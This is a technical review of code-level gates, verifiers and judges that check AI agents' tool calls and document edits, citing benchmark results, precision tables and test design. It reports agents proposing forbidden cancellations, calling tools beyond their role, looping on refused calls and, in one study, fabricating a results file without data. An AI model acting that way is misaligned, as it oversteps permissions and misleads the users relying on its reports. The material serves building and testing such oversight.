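Reddy and colleagues used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench conversations described earlier. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, so an agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. Code that only applies JSON Patch is just as permissive and would approve the draft order in edit 2 without returning an error.

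The team added four gates, small functions that read the proposed call and the database before the call runs. One refuses cancellations that the policy forbids, one checks baggage charges, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with different random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

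Blocking a write can raise success because the agent can still take the correct action afterwards, whereas a wrong cancellation that goes through has already made the result wrong. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something.

The gates were far from equally good. This table includes a fifth rule, on basic-economy tickets, which the team tested but left out of the final four:

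| Rule | Refusals | Correct refusals | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | -2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The last column shows how success changed when the team removed one rule from the set of five. Only the cancellation rule helped by this measure. Removing the passenger rule raised success even though all nine of its refusals were correct. That could be chance, but a correct refusal also leaves the task unfinished if the agent can't find another way to do it.

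Reddy and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution didn't contain the refused write. This can overstate how often the rules refuse correctly, because a write can be missing from the reference solution and still be permitted. They also wrote the gates from the same policy that the test tasks were built around, and didn't test them on new tasks.

Gates did not raise the success rate where the tools already enforced their own rules. On eight retail tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference within chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in a gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. So if the system that stores a purchase order already rejects a wrong total with a clear error, repeating the check in a gate mostly adds another place for a bug.

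The evidence is less certain for GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but the team ran each task only five times and didn't repeat the experiment, and the true gain could plausibly be from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates refused a write in 43 of 250 runs, so this model still proposed forbidden changes. On three tasks, the gates refused writes and the model did worse than without them.

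### How rules come to refuse correct work

Some rules are wrong because the written policy was mistranslated into code. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate company policies into rules for code to enforce. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are needed. The team applied the rule to recordings of earlier runs and found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

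Another policy required agents to identify the customer before doing anything else. The generated rule blocked every tool, including the two that look customers up, until the agent had identified the customer. The equivalent for the purchase order would be a rule that blocks all writes to `/approval` until `/approval/status` is "approved".

Yu and colleagues also checked the refusals of their finished rules against a second, hand-written set of rules. The second set matched all 228 refusals in the airline tasks and 153 of 159 in retail. This agreement overstates the precision of the finished rules, because both sets misread the airline's policy in the same way. They refused cabin upgrades to basic-economy passengers who kept their flights, which the airline allows. The team found four of these false refusals only by going through individual cases.

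People can sometimes reasonably disagree about whether a refusal was right. A separate model reviewed 109 refusals and considered 57 of them unnecessary. In 48 of those, the customer had said "yes" once to several changes, but the rules required a new "yes" for each. Someone has to decide what the policy means before precision can be used to judge whether such refusals were right.

### What LeanGuard stopped

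LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. Sankar and colleagues proved that the software admits a call only if the formal policy allows it. The proof doesn't cover whether the formal policy matches the English one.

They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 changes that the formal policy forbids. With LeanGuard they made none, and it stopped 1,702 calls across two settings, one with bare refusals and one with explained refusals:

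| Category | Typical case | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | The customer hasn't confirmed the change or doesn't own the order | 572 |
| Invalid invocation | The agent may not use this tool, or the arguments have the wrong form | 551 |
| Temporal incompatibility | A required earlier step is missing | 411 |
| Policy prohibition | The policy rules the action out altogether | 313 |
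| State incompatibility | The record is in the wrong state, such as a return before delivery | 157 |

A call can fall into more than one category, so the counts add up to more than the number of calls.

Of the 551 invalid invocations, 534 were calls to a tool that didn't belong to the agent, and only 17 had arguments that failed the schema. Nearly all of the 534 came from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's phone directly instead of telling the customer what to do. In an editing system, the 17 correspond to edit 1, which a schema stops, and the 534 are more like writes to another role's fields, which a path list stops.

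Sankar and colleagues don't report the precision of their rules. But 164 of the refusals for a missing or wrongly timed step came only from two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, like the over-tight contracts in RevGuard's tests.

| Setting | Tasks completed | Calls stopped | Refused actions later recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% | – | – |
| Bare refusal | 68.9% | 983 | 34 of 620 |
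| Refusal with an explanation | 70.9% | 719 | 48 of 526 |

The drop with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller drop with explanations could be. Almost all of the loss was in retail, where most of the over-strict refusals also occurred, but the team didn't test whether those refusals caused the loss.

Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success, but LeanGuard didn't. One likely reason is that only 28 of the 1,390 unguarded runs contained forbidden changes (33 in total), so blocking those changes could prevent few task failures.

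In a separate test with malicious instructions, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but its read-only settings also cut the success rate of ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

### When the check itself crashes

When a check crashes, the software still has to allow or refuse the edit. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, meaning that the call goes ahead, so that a bug in a gate can't block correct work. LeanGuard fails closed, meaning that it refuses the call. A fault in how the surrounding code handled the precision of prices caused 72 of LeanGuard's 1,702 stopped calls. It is unclear from these counts how many of the 72 the policy would have allowed.

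A document verifier should fail closed so that an agent can't get past a rule by crashing its check. But this means one bug can block every edit to a document. If an order has a unit price of 0.333 and the verifier can't handle that number, it will refuse every edit to the order, even a correction to the delivery note, until a developer fixes the code.

The wording of a rule can decide the matter without anyone noticing. Take two rules about approvals:

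```
Approve only if the manager's consent is on file.
Do not approve if the manager's objection is on file.
```

If the software can't find the file, the first rule refuses the approval and the second allows it. Likewise, when a fact is missing in NOMOS, the first type of rule refuses the action and the second allows it. Yu and colleagues prefer the first type for confirmations and permissions.

The log should also record crashes separately from refusals. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of agents' operations. In one setup, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 inputs. Each of these failures blocked the operation, so a simple count of prevented operations made a broken reviewer look very strict. Enforcing a schema on the reviewer's answers fixed the problem. With the schema enforced, the larger Qwen3.5-27B still refused five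 or six lawful requests in every run, and these were false refusals rather than crashes.

The agent should also learn that the check failed, since otherwise it may "correct" a patch that had nothing wrong with it.

### Bare refusals and explained ones

In LeanGuard's bare setting, the agent learned only that the software hadn't executed its call. In the other setting, it received the name of the violated rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Sankar and colleagues counted an action as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried the action out. Explanations raised the share of refused actions that were recovered from 5.5% to 9.1%. Some of the remaining actions should not have been carried out, because the policy forbade them or the agent had already done them.

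*MetaPermit* (2026), a study of access control for agents, found a larger effect on 70 cases that involved attacks. Agents completed the user's task after half of the refusals that gave a reason, and after about a third of those that gave a generic message or no message.

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested which part of an explanation helps. Two models planned moves in 50 small text-adventure games. A validator rejected any plan that contained an impossible command, and the model had up to four attempts in total.

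| What the validator returned | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The error message | 14 | 8 |
| The location of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus valid alternatives, as JSON | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the alternatives, and the format hardly mattered. These are small, old models, and a current one may need less help, but adding alternatives to a refusal takes little work. For edit 2, the verifier could give only the location by replying that `/approval/status` is not permitted. A better reply would add that the agent may write to `/lines`, `/total`, `/note` and `/phase` during draft, and that it can request approval by submitting the order for review. The list should contain only locations and values that the agent is allowed to see.

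Software can also work out the correction itself. LeanGuard's search tries up to 32 small changes to a refused call and returns the first version it can prove the policy allows. Sankar and colleagues ran it on 1,613 recorded refusals. In 252 of these, the argument values were at fault. The rest needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or no action. The search repaired 88 of the 252, usually within a few milliseconds.

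Most of the repairs (64) sent a refund to the original payment method. Another 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The policy allows payment by card, but the customer may not want it. The agents never received the repairs, so their effect on live tasks is unknown. In 22 cases, an agent later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded.

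A repair for edit 5 could set the total to 240. But conditions A and B would also accept cutting the price of L2, so a designer has to specify which fields a repair may change. Here that would be only the total, because it follows from the other values.

### Retry loops

In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept trying after repeated refusals from the gate, and all five runs failed. LeanGuard's agents responded to 30% of refusals without an explanation by sending the same call again, which the software refused again. When refusals included an explanation, the agents repeated the call 22% of the time.

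A clear refusal message doesn't always stop a model from repeating a faulty call. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a model that sent the same faulty call four more times after a refusal named the missing fields. Extra attempts don't help much either if the model learns nothing new. On 15 of Ray and Goyal's games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight led to no additional wins when the validator returned only its error message.

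The position of the message can also affect what an agent does next. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) removed a failed call from the conversation and added a note about it to the user's earlier message. Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after errors that it couldn't fix, and adding "Do not call any tool again" didn't stop it in any of 60 tests. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Other models behaved differently, so a team should test this with its own model.

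Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the agent should do next, and the same sorting works for refused patches:

| What happened | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary failure | Another process has briefly locked the order | Send the same patch again |
| Fixable error | The total doesn't match the amounts | Correct the patch |
| Outdated version | A colleague has changed the note | Read the order again and redo the edit |
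| No permission | The patch writes to `/internal` | Stop and tell the user |
| Unknown outcome | The connection dropped during the commit | Find out whether the edit went through |

The last row comes from *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which recommends telling the model that the outcome is unknown and that it must check before repeating the call. If a patch that adds a line at `/lines/-` succeeded the first time and the agent repeats it, the order will contain the line twice. A version check prevents this, because the first commit changed the version.

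The "no permission" row matters because an agent that can't proceed may make something up. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service that refused access. Without guidance, the agent wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, although it had no data to put in it. When it received a message that retrying wouldn't help and that it should inform the user, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. An editing agent that can't open the price list could similarly invent a price, as in the earlier example of L3.

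Software can stop the simplest loops itself. If the agent resends an identical patch and neither the document nor the rules have changed, the software can refuse it again without rerunning the checks. After two or three refusals, it can pass the edit to a person together with the reasons. That person may find that the agent was stuck, or that the patch was right and the rule needs changing, as with the new price of L1.

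## Choosing a set of checks and testing it

Every check takes work to write and maintain and can refuse a correct edit, so few teams will want all of them. The eight faulty edits to the purchase order help show which checks a system can omit.

### Which check stops which edit

The table is based on the order's basic schema, the earlier list of phases and paths, the verifier's acceptance rule, and conditions A, B and C. "Depends" means the result varies with how the designer writes the rule or, for the semantic verifier, with a model's judgement.

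| Faulty edit | Schema | Phase and path rules | Full-state verifier | Restricted view | Version check | Semantic verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quantity written as a word | Stops | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses | Depends: the meaning is right |
| 2. Draft order approved | Depends: needs a rule that drafts are pending | Stops | Stops | Misses | Misses | Depends: must notice the approval |
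| 3. Order submitted and approved in one patch | Misses | Depends: must read the phase from the committed state | Stops | Misses | Misses | Depends: must notice the approval |
| 4. Memo fetched by a `copy` | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses | Depends: must see the copied text |
| 5. Total not updated | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses | Depends: must add up the lines |
| 6. Memo typed by the model | Misses | Misses | Depends: can search for exact words | Stops | Misses | Depends: must recognise a leak |
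| 7. Wrong line changed | Misses | Depends: scope must be L1 only | Depends: scope must be L1 only | Misses | Misses | Depends: needs the instruction |
| 8. Colleague's note erased | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Depends: must see the current note |

The full-state verifier includes the schema and path checks, so a team that builds one doesn't need those two separately. The restricted view and the version check each stop only one edit, but no other check reliably stops those two edits. The semantic verifier might catch any of the eight edits, but it isn't guaranteed to catch any of them.

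Other failures get past every rule because the rules allow them. Bai and Cai say their design doesn't cover such failures as disclosures the policy permits and misuse of information the policy lets the model see. If the company's rules let the agent put a customer's home address in the note, the software will save the note.

### A procedure for choosing

Choosing checks starts with listing the failures that would do the most harm or be hardest to undo. For a purchase order, an unauthorised approval matters more than a badly worded note.

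The next step is to work out what information the software needs to detect each failure. It helps to imagine a correct edit that looks the same to the check. In edit 7, the agent changes L2 when the user asked for L1. If the user had asked for L2, the edit would be correct, but the patch and the document before and after it would be the same as in edit 7. No check can catch this edit without the instruction or something derived from it, such as a record of the line the user clicked.

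Finally, add the cheapest check that has the information:

| Failure | Information needed | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or illegal value | The new document | Schema validation |
| Write in the wrong phase or place | The current phase and the patch's target paths | Phase and path rules |
| Hidden value fetched by the patch | The paths the patch reads from | A source scope, or a patch format without `copy`, `move` and `test` |
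| Fields that contradict each other | The whole new document | An invariant |
| Forbidden change between two valid documents | The old and new documents | An invariant that compares them |
| Confidential text typed by the model | What the prompt contains | A restricted view |
| Edit based on an outdated document | The version the model read | A version check |
| Edit that doesn't match the request | The instruction | A narrower write scope if the user selects the item, otherwise a semantic verifier or a person |

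For the purchase order, suppose the company worries most about unauthorised approvals, a leaked memo, wrong totals, lost delivery instructions and orders for the wrong product. Ordinary code can handle the first four with path rules, a restricted view, a source scope, condition B and a version number. To guard against orders for the wrong product, the company could have users click on a line before they type a request, and send only the remaining typed requests to a semantic verifier.

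The checks needed depend on the document. A schema, a path list with one entry and a version check would probably be enough for an agent that only switches one setting on or off in a configuration file with no secrets or sums.

Running time rarely matters when choosing between checks written in code. In Gupta's *AgentTrustCI* (2026), three such checks together took an average of 3.4 microseconds on small examples. A semantic verifier is much slower because it adds a model call to every edit it reviews.

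### Designing the test edits

Each faulty edit in a test needs to be one that only one check can detect. If an edit meant to test schema validation also writes to a forbidden path, the software will refuse it even when schema validation is broken or switched off. Edit 1 tests only the schema, edit 4 only the source scope, and edit 5 only the rule about the total. Edit 2 tests only the path rules, as long as the schema has no rule about drafts.

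Testing the version check and the restricted view takes more than a prepared patch. The version check is tested only if another program saves a change after the agent reads the order and before the agent commits. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in tests of faulty tools by checking that each planted fault took effect and checking when the evidence against it reached the agent. The restricted view acts before the model writes anything, so its test has to examine the prompt. A developer can put an unusual string, such as "ZEBRA-7731", in the memo and search every prompt for it.

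The test also needs correct edits, because software that refused every edit would stop every fault. Some of them should be easy to mistake for faults, such as a patch that both changes a quantity and submits the order, an edit that shortens a note, or one that adds a line with a rounded amount.

AgentTrustCI, a Java framework that follows this design, applies three checks to recorded agent runs. A policy check examines which tools the agent called and with what arguments. A grounding check searches the agent's answer for names, numbers and quotations that don't appear in the tools' output. A trajectory check examines the order of the calls.

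Gupta wrote 55 cases. Thirty contain a fault, ten for each check, and 25 are correct. Ten of the correct cases are designed to reveal overly strict rules by including something a rule might wrongly reject, such as an extra read that the workflow allows.

| Checks switched on | Faults caught, out of 30 | Correct cases refused, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 10 | 0 |
| Grounding | 10 | 0 |
| Trajectory | 10 | 0 |
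| All three | 30 | 0 |

In one case, a user asks for the details of a product. The agent searches the catalogue, fetches the product and describes it correctly, but the workflow allows only a direct fetch, without the search. Only the trajectory check rejects the run.

The even split in the table comes from how Gupta wrote the cases. It shows that the code works and that each check catches faults the others can't, but not how often one check, several or none would catch a real fault. Gupta used no live agent and no real recordings, and proposes a larger study in which two reviewers label real runs and the rules are frozen before the test. A team with a log of past edits can run a small version of this study by writing its rules from the older edits and testing them on the newer ones.

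### Recording what each check catches

AgentTrustCI stops at the first failed check, which is sensible in production but hides any other faults in the same run. A test works better if it runs every check separately on every edit and records each result. A team can then calculate which edits any combination of code checks would stop. A restricted view changes the patches the agent writes, so measuring its effect requires running the whole test again.

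The next step is to remove one check at a time from the full set and count the faulty edits that then get through. A check that stops many edits on its own may add little to the others. If removing a check lets no additional faulty edits through, either the check is redundant or the test has no faults of the kind it catches. Removing each check also shows which false refusals disappear without it.

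Results should be kept separate for each check, because an overall score can hide a serious fault. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) deliberately broke parts of an agent that takes food and drink orders. They tested it with 238 cases in 23 groups, each aimed at a different part. For six of the seven faults, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, while the matching group's pass rate fell by 25 to 91 points. The large drops are expected because each group targets its own part, but someone watching only the overall rate could have mistaken the small drops for noise.

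Their harness also reports a group with no cases as "uncovered" instead of 100%, and four groups had no cases. It starts a fresh copy of the system for every full run. Before they added this, orders left over from one run made tests fail in the next, and the planted faults seemed to have spread. A purchase order test should likewise start each case from a clean copy of the order.

### When two checks catch the same edits

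Suppose a company tests 100 faulty edits. The schema stops 30 and the path rules stop 40. If the two checks caught edits independently, 70% of the edits would get past the schema and 60% of those would also get past the path rules. That is 42 edits, so together the checks would stop 58. But the company finds that 25 edits fall to both:

| | Path rules refuse | Path rules accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
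| Schema refuses | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Schema accepts | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The schema and the path rules together stop 25 + 5 + 15 = 45 edits. The schema stops 30 on its own, but the path rules already stop 25 of those, so adding the schema stops only five more. Such overlap is likely when a model that writes in the wrong place also tends to invent fields that the schema bans.

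The company then builds a full-state verifier that includes both checks, and it stops 70 of the 100 faulty edits. Its additional rules, such as the one on the sum of the amounts, stop 25 of those. The verifier also refuses 18 of 900 correct edits, so about 80% of its 88 refusals are right. The company can choose its next check by looking at the 30 faulty edits that still get through. If most of them are outdated edits, a version check will help more than another invariant.

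Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between gates on 1,119 labelled agent actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud services. The gates were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges. A gate should block 560 of the actions.

| Pair of gates | Misses of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
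|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | about 8 of 560 | 7 of 560 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | about 6 of 560 | 29 of 560 |

So a second judge added much less than its own accuracy suggests, and a judge from another company was hardly better. The rules and the judge missed different actions, which supports combining code with a semantic verifier instead of two semantic verifiers. However, Yang's tests couldn't establish that rules and judges fail independently, because nobody was trying to get past the gates, and the rules missed 53% of a set of cloud actions they weren't written for.

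A gate's score when tested alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but it stopped no additional actions when the rules were combined with any three judges. All but one of the actions it newly blocked had already been caught by every judge.

A team also has to decide in advance how to count edits that a check sends to a person for review. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as stopped and 9.8% if they don't, and switching between the two counting methods reversed five of Yang's conclusions. If nobody will be available to review the edits, the test shouldn't count them as stopped.

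Yang also recorded which model answered each call and found that, for 50 of 112 batches, the provider had used a different version of Claude Opus from the one requested. Without that record, a team could attribute the effect of a different model to a change in its checks.

### What zero misses prove

A check that misses nothing in a test may still miss edits later. Suppose the test edits are a random sample of the faults that matter, and the check misses a share p of such faults. The chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

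```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Trials without a miss | The true miss rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 9 | about 28% |
| 25 | about 11% |
| 200 | about 1.5% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A check that misses 28% of a certain kind of edit would still get through nine trials without a miss about one time in twenty. Bai and Cai's test of hidden sources used nine prepared patches, while Zhang and colleagues injected each fault into PatchBoard 200 times. The same formula applies to false refusals. Gupta's 25 correct cases all passed, but even if they were a random sample, the false refusal rate could be as high as 11%.

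For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. Each trial has to use a different patch, because repeating the same one adds nothing. Gupta timed each setting 82,500 times, but the test had only 55 cases.

Hand-written tests aren't a random sample either, so these limits are only a rough guide. A bug in code usually affects every edit of one kind and no others. A path check that doesn't decode `~1` may still pass 200 tests if none of the paths has a slash in a name. It is therefore better to choose edits that cover the ways the code could fail, such as encoded slashes, writes to a parent, moves, and array elements that change position. Five of Bai and Cai's cases cover another risk, a protected field that closely resembles one the model is allowed to see.

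### Changing the rules later

Rules change when a company adds a field, a role or a phase, and a change meant to fix one refusal can cause another. The simplest protection is to keep the test edits, run them under the old and new rules, and have someone approve every result that differs. Gupta warns against automatically updating the expected results to match what the agent now does, because a new mistake would then become an expected result.

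Loosening a rule can have surprising effects when permissions run out after a number of uses. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example in which an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The software goes through the permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The first permission allows one deletion of B and the second allows one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object:

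| Calls | Old permissions | New permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | A uses the second, B uses the first | A uses the first, and the software refuses B |
| Delete A, then A again | The software refuses the second call | Both calls go through |

The wider permission blocks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. Testing the calls one at a time wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test that deletes B first. A plain path list doesn't have this problem because writing to a path doesn't use up the permission. A purchase order system would have it if, for example, the agent could submit only a limited number of orders a day.

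Agenra is a language for writing such permissions. Its checker compares the old and new versions and tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old permissions allowed will still work. Shivakumar and colleagues tested the checker on 51 changes, of which 21 kept every workflow intact and 30 broke at least one. It approved all 21 and none of the 30, and a check typically took about a tenth of a second in their timing tests.

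They wrote the 51 changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how the checker would handle a typical year of maintenance. They also tried one real change, which raised the free message limit in an app builder called Dyad from five to ten. The checker approved it, but their model differed from the real program, which returns failed messages to the user's allowance and resets the limit after a time.

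An approved change can also be unsafe. In an application that sends a report once, raising the limit to two sends left every existing workflow working but also allowed a second send. A team therefore needs separate sets of tests for edits the checks must still accept and those they must still reject.

Making small deliberate mistakes in the rules, such as deleting a condition or swapping two fields, can also show whether the tests catch errors. If no test then fails, the suite has a gap. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 such changes to their policies and checked whether a forbidden action was possible and whether a useful one still was. Of those changes, 31 affected neither outcome.

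### Checking the workflow before it runs

Some mistakes are in the workflow itself. Suppose the company adds a phase called "on hold" and forgets to allow any transition out of it. Every attempt to move an order out of that phase will fail, but a test won't reveal the problem unless it puts an order on hold.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that looks for such mistakes without running the agent. The tool, built for four common agent frameworks, treats the workflow as a graph of steps and connections. It checks, among other things, that no step is a dead end and that every step can lead to an exit. It can also check that every route to a sensitive tool passes through a human. When a check fails, it usually prints a route that leads to the problem. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but doesn't connect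 it to the step that sends them, so those replies never go out.

Agentproof found structural faults in five of 18 workflows that the team had written, some with planted defects. It also gave ten warnings that a workflow had no human step, some of them arguable because the task carried little risk. The team also ran ten random simulations of each workflow's graph. The graph check found one route that these simulations missed, on which an email was drafted without a review. Checking a graph of 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second, and the workflows in the test had at most about 12 steps.

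For the purchase order, the same method could confirm that no order reaches the "ordered" phase without passing through review. A further check could confirm that whenever an invariant links several fields, the agent is allowed to write to all of them in the same phase. This check would have caught the path list that left out `/total`.

The graph doesn't show what a model will write or whether a manager reads an order before approving it. Agentproof also identifies human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name, so it would classify a step called `manager_approval` as a model call. Xavier and colleagues consider explicit labels the most reliable solution, although developers would have to add them.
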